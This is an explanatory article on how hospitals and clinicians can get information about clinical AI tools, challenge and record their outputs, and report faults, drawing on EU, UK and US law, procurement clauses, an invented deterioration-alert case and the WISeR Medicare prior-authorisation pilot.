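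| Duty or right | Who owes it | Who can rely on it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a medical device | Manufacturer | Users of the device | May 2021 |
| Instructions under the AI Act | Provider | The hospital, as deployer | 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices |
| Human oversight | Provider (design) and hospital (staffing) | The staff assigned to oversight, through the hospital | 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices |
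| Explanation of a decision under the AI Act | Hospital | The affected patient, for certain listed uses only | 2 December 2027 |
| Information about an automated decision under the GDPR | Hospital, usually | The patient | May 2018 |

Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendments also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products, which had been due to start in August 2027.

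The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If AI helps an emergency department decide that a patient can wait, the patient may be able to demand an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. If AI misreads a scan, the patient would usually have no such right, because Annex III does not list diagnostic imaging. Article 86 gives clinicians no right to an explanation in either case.

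The GDPR already gives patients a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, in a case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that the person must get an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a formula alone is not enough. But the right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so it rarely helps when a clinician actually made the decision.

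A hospital that buys a system in 2027 may wait a long time for the AI Act's protection. Systems already on the market when the Act's duties start generally become subject to them only after a significant change in design, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices into a different part of the Act, which would leave most high-risk requirements to device law. It would therefore be unwise for a hospital to leave a requirement out of its contract in the expectation that the AI Act will impose it.

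### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, manufacturers must supply labelling and instructions under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

In England, two NHS standards on clinical risk may be more useful to a clinician. DCB0129 requires the supplier of a health IT system to keep a hazard log and write a safety case. DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the system to do the same for its own use, and to appoint a clinical safety officer. These standards cover health software that is not a medical device, so they may apply to a risk score that has no device label. A nurse who wants to know whether anyone foresaw a particular failure can ask the clinical safety officer for the hazard log.

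Data protection law, as amended in 2025, lets patients contest significant decisions made solely by automated means and ask for human intervention. Anyone can also send a freedom of information request to an NHS body, which is how NHS Lothian's inventory became public. Such a request is too slow for a question about today's patient, but it can show whether the hospital holds any validation results.

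### What to put in the contract

Nonalgorithmic suggests that American hospitals require the 31 attributes in each purchase agreement and again with every model update. That is a sensible start, since suppliers of certified record software have already prepared this information for their own tools. The list still needs the product name, version, alert threshold and logs.

The sample below covers those gaps. The time limits are illustrative, and a hospital's lawyers will need to adapt the wording to local law.

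| Subject | Sample clause |
|---|---|
| Identity | The supplier will state the product name, legal manufacturer, device identifier if there is one, software release and model identifier, and will name any other company's AI model in the product. |
| Intended use | For each version, the supplier will state the intended use, patients, users, setting and role in decisions, with all exclusions and known failures. Where it has no evidence, it will write "not tested". |
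| Performance | The supplier will report sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value at the hospital's threshold, with the reference standard, the prevalence, the number of patients, results by age, sex and care setting, and the share of cases that the product could not analyse. |
| Inputs | The supplier will list all inputs, including any that measure race, national origin, sex, age or disability, and explain how the product handles missing values. |
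| Legal status | The supplier will state whether the product is a medical device. If it relies on an exemption, it will identify the exemption and explain how the product meets it. |
| Notice of updates | The supplier will give 30 days' written notice of any change that could alter outputs, including changes to the model, prompt or default threshold. The notice will include a new version number, a revised label, and results before and after the change on the same test cases. For an urgent safety fix, the supplier will give notice within one working day. |
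| Other companies' models | The supplier will use a fixed version of any outside model where the model's provider offers one, and will tell the hospital within two working days of learning of a change. |
| Delay and return | The hospital may postpone a non-urgent update for 90 days and may return to the previous version if its own tests show worse results. |
| Logs | For each output, the supplier will store the time, version, inputs, score, threshold and settings for the period that the hospital specifies. It will deliver them in a searchable format within five working days of a request, including after the contract ends. |
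| Named contact | The supplier will name a person and a deputy responsible for safety questions. They will acknowledge a question within one working day and answer it in writing within ten. |
| Display | The product will show its name and version with each output, and a link to the label for that version. |
| Sharing | The hospital may share the label and performance results with its staff, patients, regulators and other hospitals. Staff may discuss the product's faults publicly. |
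| Remedy | If the supplier fails to provide a label, notice or log on time, the hospital may suspend use and payment until it does. |

The notice clause probably matters most after installation. Suppose a supplier of a deterioration model sends notice of a new release, with results on 500 of the hospital's past cases. The old release flagged 50 patients, 20 of whom deteriorated. The new one flags 30, 16 of whom deteriorated. The new release would produce 16 fewer false alarms but miss four more patients who deteriorated. A committee could accept that, ask for a lower threshold, or postpone the update until the wards have another check in place.

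A recent American case shows why the hospital should have access to the logs. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records through a lawsuit. According to the reports that followed, the AI in Texas had approved 62% of requests, and 84% had approval after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the cases that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). Calculating that figure requires a record of both the AI's result and the final decision. WISeR deals with payment, not diagnosis, but a hospital needs the same two items for each patient to measure how often its staff correct an AI system.

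Suppliers can reasonably object to some of these clauses. A company that builds on another company's model can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about, which is why the sample counts the notice period from the day the company learns of the change. A supplier may also regard its prompt as a trade secret. A workable compromise is for the supplier to log only the prompt's version number, and to disclose the text in confidence if the hospital is investigating harm. Detailed logs contain patient data and cost money to store, so the hospital should decide how long it needs them. Six months, the AI Act's minimum, would be too short for a complaint that arrives a year after treatment.

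A supplier has less justification for refusing to state the product's intended use, its version or the results of tests the company has already done. A supplier that won't put these in a contract may be protecting itself in case someone later compares them with what the product did. The hospital can take the refusal into account when it chooses between products.

Small hospitals have less bargaining power. They can negotiate through a purchasing group, or attach a published format such as CHAI's model card to the contract, which the supplier may already have filled in. The hospital still has to read the answers, since "None" under known biases would satisfy a clause that only required a completed card. The best time to add terms to an existing contract is usually the next renewal or paid upgrade, though a supplier may agree to provide a named contact and update notices sooner, as these take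 little effort.

Vendor contracts don't cover models that a hospital's own staff build or chatbots that doctors use on personal accounts. The hospital can require the same documents from its internal team before approving a model. It can only offer an approved alternative to personal chatbots and make the rules clear.

### Making the information reachable

The contract binds the supplier to the hospital, so a clinician benefits only if the hospital passes the information on. To do that, the hospital needs an inventory of its AI systems with a named owner. For each system, the inventory should list the name staff see on the screen, the product's real name and supplier, the current and past versions with their dates, the wards that use it, the threshold, and the contact. It should also include the hospital's copy of the product label for every version.

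Inventories go out of date because nobody is responsible for updating them when something changes. The simplest remedy is to tie updates to steps that have to happen anyway. The purchasing team could withhold the first payment until the system has an entry, and the informatics team could refuse to install a release or change a threshold until someone has recorded the date in the inventory. Once a quarter, the owner can compare the inventory with the models running in the record system and with supplier invoices. Each comparison will find systems the other misses, because a free pilot has no invoice and a model running on a supplier's servers may not appear in the record system.

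The final step is a link from the output to the right entry. It should lead to the hospital's own inventory, since a supplier's website won't give the local threshold. For an invented product, the line under a score might read:

*Deterioration risk 0.64 (alert at 0.60). ExampleScore 4.2, Example Health Ltd. For adults on general wards. Details and contact.*

A nurse in a children's unit could read those 20 or so words and see almost at once that something was wrong. Everyone who sees the score should be able to open the link, including agency nurses and trainees, who are the least likely to know whom to ask. The hospital can test this by choosing ten outputs from the past week and asking ward staff to find the version and label for each. If they can't do it within a couple of minutes, clinicians don't yet have the information, even if it is in the contract.

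## Making, recording and reporting a challenge

A clinician who can open the link beside a score has most of the facts needed for a challenge, but may have only a minute or two to use them. The order of the checks therefore matters, because some protect the patient immediately and others can wait.

### At the bedside

1. Decide how urgent the decision is. What could happen to the patient in the next few minutes if nobody acts?
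2. If delay is dangerous, treat the patient first and argue about the output later.
3. Check the data that the system used.
4. Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the AI system.
5. Accept the output, override it, or escalate to someone with more authority or expertise.

Clinicians can treat an urgent problem without following the alert. A patient with an oxygen saturation of 82% needs oxygen whatever the score. In the Nevada emergency department, the woman's low blood pressure needed treatment at once, but staff could have decided later whether the sepsis flag was right. If a clinician has to choose before finishing the checks, the option that is easier to reverse is usually better. An extra set of observations does little harm if the alert was false, but a litre of fluid is hard to remove from the body.

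For step 3, the most common problems to look for are another patient's result, an old value, a missing value and a wrong unit. For step 4, the clinician can examine the patient, repeat a measurement with different equipment, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the output.

Escalation is the right choice when the clinician lacks the authority to override, or when the evidence conflicts and a mistake would be serious. It works best with a specific request and a time limit, such as "Please see her within 15 minutes".

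| Within one minute | Before the end of the shift | In a later review |
|---|---|---|
| Is the output about this patient, and how old is it? | Repeat any doubtful test | Which version and settings produced the output? |
| Does the patient look as ill, or as well, as the output suggests? | Ask a colleague to examine the patient | How accurate is that version in similar patients? |
| Is an input plainly wrong or missing? | Save the exact output and its time | Did the same fault affect other patients? |
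| Is the patient plainly outside the stated use? | Write the record | Did anyone change the system recently? |

Most overrides need only a one-line reason. If a ward gets 20 alerts a day and staff override 14, writing a five-minute record for each override would take 70 minutes. A full record is needed when someone else has to respond, because the clinician suspects a fault, the patient was harmed or nearly harmed, or the same error keeps recurring.

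### What a challenge can rest on

| Ground | Proof it needs | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient data | The value the system used, the correct value, and the time of each | Ward staff, or the informatics team if a data link failed |
| Outside the intended use | The label for that version, and the fact about the patient or task that doesn't fit | Whoever approved the local use |
| Known weakness | Test results for that version in similar patients | The hospital's AI committee and the developer |
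| Contrary clinical evidence | A finding the system didn't use, with its time and the name of the person who made it | The treating team |
| Changed version | The date of the change, and results from the same cases before and after it | The developer or the informatics team |

Wrong data is the easiest ground for a challenge to prove, because anyone can check the value and many systems will recalculate the score after a correction. The new score shows whether the error caused the alert. If it falls only from 0.71 to 0.70, the wrong value wasn't the cause.

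Clinical evidence that contradicts the system's output often determines what happens to the patient, but one case is a poor basis for changing the software. A known weakness in the model can justify a review of its use, though it rarely settles an individual case.

A challenge is hardest to prove when it rests on a change of version. If alerts rise from 30 a week to 50 after an update, the cause may be the update or sicker patients on the ward that week. Running the same stored cases through both versions shows whether the update changed the alerts, because the patients are identical. A ward nurse can't run this test and need only write "more alerts since Monday's update, cause unknown" and ask the informatics team to investigate.

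### A deterioration alert after bowel surgery

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after surgeons removed part of his bowel. At 02:10 the hospital's deterioration model, ExampleScore 4.2, raises an alert because his risk score is 0.71, above the threshold of 0.60. Under the hospital's protocol, the nurse has 15 minutes to call the rapid response team unless a doctor cancels the call.

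She goes to the bed before opening the details. The man is awake, breathing quietly and speaking in full sentences, so she has time to check. If he were gasping or confused, she would call the team at once.

The list of inputs includes a breathing rate of 41. She counts his breaths for a full minute and gets 14, so somebody probably reversed the digits. The heart rate of 112 is correct. She enters 14, and at 02:20 the system recalculates the risk as 0.54, below the threshold.

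The nurse has now shown that the alert depended on a typing error. But the man's heart rate was 84 in the evening, and he says his belly hurts more than it did then. It is tense and tender when she presses it. The model doesn't use examination findings, so this is new evidence, and after bowel surgery it could mean that the join is leaking. The lower score is no reason to wait, because the model misses some patients who deteriorate.

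At 02:22 she phones the surgeon on call and says, "The alert came from a mistyped breathing rate, and the corrected score is under the threshold. But his heart rate has gone from 84 to 112 and his belly is tense. Can you come now? If not, I'll call the rapid response team." The surgeon cancels the team call, examines the man at 02:35 and orders a CT scan, which shows a leak. Surgeons repair it before dawn.

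Her challenge was correct and the man was seriously ill. The record has to state both, because a reader who saw only "false alert, typing error" might conclude that he had been well. Researchers studying the model's accuracy who saw only an alert followed by an emergency operation would count a success for the model, although its score for the correct data was below the threshold.

The nurse also mentions that the ward had moved to release 4.2 the day before. The informatics team runs 200 stored cases through the old and new releases, and both flag the same 23 patients, so the update probably didn't cause the alert. But the team finds that the record software accepts a breathing rate of 41 without confirmation.

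| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | ExampleScore, Example Health Ltd |
| Version and settings | Release 4.2, alert at 0.60 |
| Time and place | 3 November 2026, 02:10, surgical ward |
| Output | Deterioration risk 0.71, with an alert to call the rapid response team |
| Input fault | Breathing rate entered as 41; nurse counted 14. Corrected score 0.54 at 02:20 |
| Ground | Wrong patient data |
| Other evidence | Heart rate up from 84 to 112; abdomen tense and tender |
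| Action taken | Nurse phoned surgeon at 02:22; surgeon cancelled team call and examined patient at 02:35 |
| Outcome | CT showed a leak; surgeons repaired it; patient recovered |
| Questions | Why did the record accept 41? Did release 4.2 change the alerts? |
| Answers | No check on unusual rates, so informatics added a prompt. Same 23 of 200 test cases flagged by both releases |

The nurse could fill in every row except the last before her shift ended. The hospital's copy should identify the patient, but staff should normally remove the patient's identity from any copy they send to the developer.

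### Where the challenge goes

Clinicians should record the clinical facts and the decision in the patient's notes, and report the suspected fault through the hospital's safety reporting system, whose staff can look for other affected patients and, if necessary, have the software switched off. This separation also matters legally in the United States, where federal law can keep a report to a recognised patient safety organisation out of a lawsuit but doesn't protect the medical record.

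The hospital should then send the developer the record, without the patient's identity, and ask for a written answer by a set date. The developer can rerun the case only if it has the version, settings and inputs.

A regulator's incident scheme is for serious harm, or a fault that could cause it, in software that counts as a medical device:

| | Where clinicians can report | What hospitals must do | Manufacturer's deadline |
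|---|---|---|---|
| United States | MedWatch, the FDA's voluntary scheme | Within ten working days, report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed |
| European Union | The national device authority | Depends on national law | 15 days; ten for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; two for a serious public health threat |
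| United Kingdom | The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, or the national device incident centres in Scotland and Northern Ireland | NHS bodies in England record safety events in a national service | In Great Britain, the same limits as in the EU |

In the case above, the typing error harmed nobody, so a report to the hospital and the supplier of the record software would be enough. Suppose somebody had typed 14 for a true rate of 41, no alert had appeared, and the man had collapsed. An American hospital could not dismiss that as a typing mistake, because the FDA's reporting rules cover user error that may have contributed to a serious injury. The EU's definition of a serious incident also includes faults that might have led to serious harm, even indirectly.

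These reporting schemes do not cover software that no regulator treats as a medical device. Clinicians may be able to report a problem with a note-writing tool or an exempt risk score only to the hospital and the supplier.

Reports about AI often lack the facts that would make them useful. In a 2024 paper in npj Digital Medicine, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports to the FDA about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI, but 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. A reader who can't tell whether the AI contributed is unlikely to find out whether the model, the threshold or a data link was at fault.

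An earlier review suggests that input data is a good place to look for problems. Lyell and colleagues, in the Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association in 2023, studied 266 reports to the FDA and found that problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. Errors in how people used the devices made up 7% but were about four times as likely to cause harm. Both reviews include only problems that somebody noticed and reported, so neither can establish how often AI systems fail. Input problems may also be overrepresented, because a wrong input is easier to notice than a model that misses one patient in three.

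Clinicians may not know how to report a problem. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses, and two worried about how to document poor performance so that somebody would fix it. A hospital could remove most of that difficulty by putting a "report this output" button beside each result to fill in the system, version, time and inputs automatically.

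### Disagreement that survives the checks

A clinician may disagree with the system's output even when every input is correct and the patient fits the system's labelled use. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines three published answers to this problem and tests each on an invented case.

A 75-year-old patient has a small clot in a minor lung artery and a history of gut bleeding and kidney disease. An AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, which stop clots growing but make bleeding more likely. The doctor would prefer to give no drug and watch the patient closely, and clinical guidelines don't settle which option is better.

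Supporters of deference think the doctor should normally follow the AI system, some because they consider it better informed than any one clinician. Others argue more mildly that when the doctor and an algorithm trained on the opinions of several experts are equally confident, the doctor should follow the algorithm. Pozzi and colleagues reply that researchers often exaggerate how well these systems perform in practice, and that accuracy is only part of a treatment decision. In the case they discuss, the patient has told the doctor about bad experiences with anticoagulants, information the system may not have. The doctor also has to explain the decision afterwards.

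Under the overruling approach, the human has the final say. Much official guidance, including the World Health Organization's, supports this approach, and the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to override the system. The objection is that such documents rarely explain when overruling is justified, so a clinician who dislikes algorithms can discard a good recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers in England, where staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously hurt. They acknowledge that similar medical cases are poorly documented. The ear disease study is more relevant, since clinicians who kept disagreeing with the AI were usually wrong, though nobody was harmed.

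The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" under which a second physician must give an opinion if an AI diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. Pozzi and colleagues object that this takes time and that the second physician may suggest yet another treatment. The point about time seems weak in their own example, since the patient is stable and a phone call takes minutes. Their better objection is that the rule requires a check only when the doctor and the system disagree. If both make the same mistake, nobody checks the diagnosis, and the doctor becomes more confident in it. A hospital could review a random sample of agreements, since it can't get a second opinion on every one.

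Pozzi and colleagues propose finding out what the disagreement is about before deciding how to respond. The doctor and the system may have used different evidence, in which case the doctor can look for what is missing or repeat a test. They may have the same evidence but weigh the risks differently, with one giving more weight to clotting and the other to bleeding. The disagreement may also be about values, which the patient has to help settle. The doctor might choose a short course of anticoagulants, which neither follows the system's output fully nor ignores it. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern every disagreement, and that a disagreement can be a useful sign of real uncertainty.

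This is the most convincing of the four positions, and it fits the five steps above, which order the checks without deciding who is right. But a compromise needs its own evidence, because a short course of anticoagulants, for example, could expose the patient to bleeding and still leave the clot undertreated. The proposal is also little help to a nurse who has to act in the next ten minutes. For such urgent cases, a hospital needs a default, such as taking the more reversible option and calling someone senior.

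### Legal exposure and protection

British clinicians are likely to be liable for harm whether they follow an AI recommendation or reject it, according to Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, a white paper based on research led from York. They call the clinician a "liability sink" because the clinician absorbs blame that partly belongs to the people who designed, sold or installed the system, as a heat sink draws heat away from an electronic component.

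Rejecting an AI recommendation and following one carry different legal risks for the clinician. If a doctor rejects a recommendation and the patient comes to harm, a lawyer will ask the doctor to justify the decision. If the doctor follows a bad recommendation, the developer may share the fault, but a claim against it is difficult because the UK's product liability law dates from 1987 and fits AI poorly. The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software in products sold after 9 December 2026, but the UK doesn't have to adopt it.

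Lawton and colleagues recommend that, until the law changes, AI tools should give clinicians information rather than recommendations. In their study, doctors held mock consultations with actors about starting insulin or having a caesarean section, using several designs of a simulated AI tool. The doctors generally preferred the design that showed relevant facts, such as the risk of the womb rupturing, without advising what to do. One doctor said a bare recommendation made the decision "very black and white when it's not".

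The distinction between information and instruction is harder to apply on a ward. A deterioration risk of 0.71 is information, but if the hospital's protocol requires a call to the rapid response team above 0.60, it is in effect an instruction to call. Restricting what the software displays would achieve little unless the hospital also let clinicians depart from the protocol for a stated reason. The study's funder, the MPS Foundation, has links to an organisation that defends doctors against claims. A patients' group might have put more weight on compensation, though the funding doesn't make the legal analysis wrong.

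Most of the ten physicians Mansi and Riedl interviewed said they would completely disregard an AI system that disagreed with them, because using it might add to their liability. One worried that a record of accepting or rejecting a recommendation could be used in a lawsuit. The physicians were reacting to an imaginary system, and the researchers note that doctors often misjudge their legal risk. Disregarding the output is probably poor protection anyway, because the software's log may show that the alert appeared, and a doctor who wrote nothing will have to reconstruct the reason for disregarding it years later.

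A clinician who overrides an alert can better defend the decision with a short note made at the time. For a sepsis alert, it might read: "Alert at 14:05 reviewed. Heart rate was 118 before pain relief, now 82. No fever, lactate normal. No antibiotics for now. Repeat observations at 15:00 and call me if heart rate exceeds 110." The note gives a reason that other doctors can judge. This matters in English law, where a doctor has a defence to negligence if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the decision and that opinion is logical. The note also includes a plan in case the doctor is wrong. The reason for following an alert is worth recording too, particularly when the treatment is risky.

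Clinicians may also worry about their jobs, especially nurses, whose hospital may discipline them for departing from a protocol. The AI Act's human oversight provisions concern the ability to override and don't expressly protect a clinician's job. Whistleblowing laws may help someone who reports a danger, but they are less clearly designed for someone who only ignores an alert. California, for example, bars health facilities from retaliating against staff who complain about patient safety, and UK and EU laws protect certain disclosures. A clinician who overrides an output and reports the reason is therefore probably better protected than one who only overrides it.

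An employment agreement can close some of the gap. A suitable clause would be: "The hospital will not discipline a clinician for overriding an AI output in good faith, within their professional competence, for a clinical reason recorded at the time." The clause should let the clinician record the reason afterwards in an emergency. It wouldn't excuse careless treatment or bind a court or professional regulator.

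### When the AI belongs to an insurer

Doctors encounter AI used by those who pay for care as well as AI they use themselves, though they may worry most about malpractice claims over their own use. In *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Systems for Healthcare Delivery* (2025), Mansi and Riedl examined 31 American lawsuits and reports of harm, and drew attention to insurers that use AI to deny claims. Of the 12 lawsuits, 11 concerned AI involved in clinical decisions, partly because the study included only AI that overlapped with physicians' work.

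WISeR, a Medicare pilot, shows how a challenge works when the doctor can't override the system. Since January 2026, doctors in six states who want assurance that Medicare will pay for certain procedures, such as epidural steroid injections, have had to seek approval in advance. Private companies use AI to assess the requests, and a clinician must review every denial.

The Texas Medical Association explains that a doctor in Texas whose request fails can resend it with more documents as often as necessary. The doctor may go ahead with the procedure without approval, but Medicare will refuse the claim unless the request is eventually approved. The grounds for a challenge are much the same as on a ward, such as an input fault (a missing scan report) or a mismatch (a coverage rule that doesn't apply to the patient). The doctor should ask which rule the request failed, which documents the reviewer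 had, and whether a clinician made the decision.

The best-known figures from WISeR, the Texas approval rates of 62% and 84%, come from press reports of what officials said, not from the records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained by suing Medicare's agency. Nonalgorithmic presents the figures alongside those records, but they already appear in EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), filed on 25 March, before the agency had released any documents. EFF attributed them to officials, citing Washington Post reports from that month. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* credits the newspaper's Washington Post Intelligence service.

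They also don't show how often people overturned an AI denial. The 58% derived from them is the share of initially unapproved requests that were approved later. PYMNTS describes the 62% as approvals "on the first submission", and a clinician still has to review any request the AI doesn't approve before it can be denied. Some of the requests approved later may have been waiting for that review, and others may have succeeded because the doctor sent missing documents. The head of Humata, another of the companies, said in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (KFF Health News) that its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval, so by the company's own account about one in eight justified requests has to wait.

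To measure true reversals, an auditor would need to know the AI's result, the final decision, and whether anyone added documents in between.

The released records contain more about delays and denials. In September, EFF published about 1,000 pages showing that two companies had denied over 20,000 requests in three months and that one request had gone unanswered for 83 days. Companies earn money from requests they deny, unless an appeal reverses the denial, and a low quality score reduces their payments by only 5% to 10%. In October, EFF released more than 800 further pages (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*).

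Some of the newer records concern whether doctors could contest a decision at all. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which the agency confronted four of the six companies. The agency told Zyter, the contractor in Arizona, that doctors and patients had received no decision letters, and complained that Virtix Health, in Washington State, had sent blank or incomplete ones. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the agency's letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care. But a doctor who receives a blank decision letter can't tell whether to send a missing scan, dispute the rule or ask for another reviewer.
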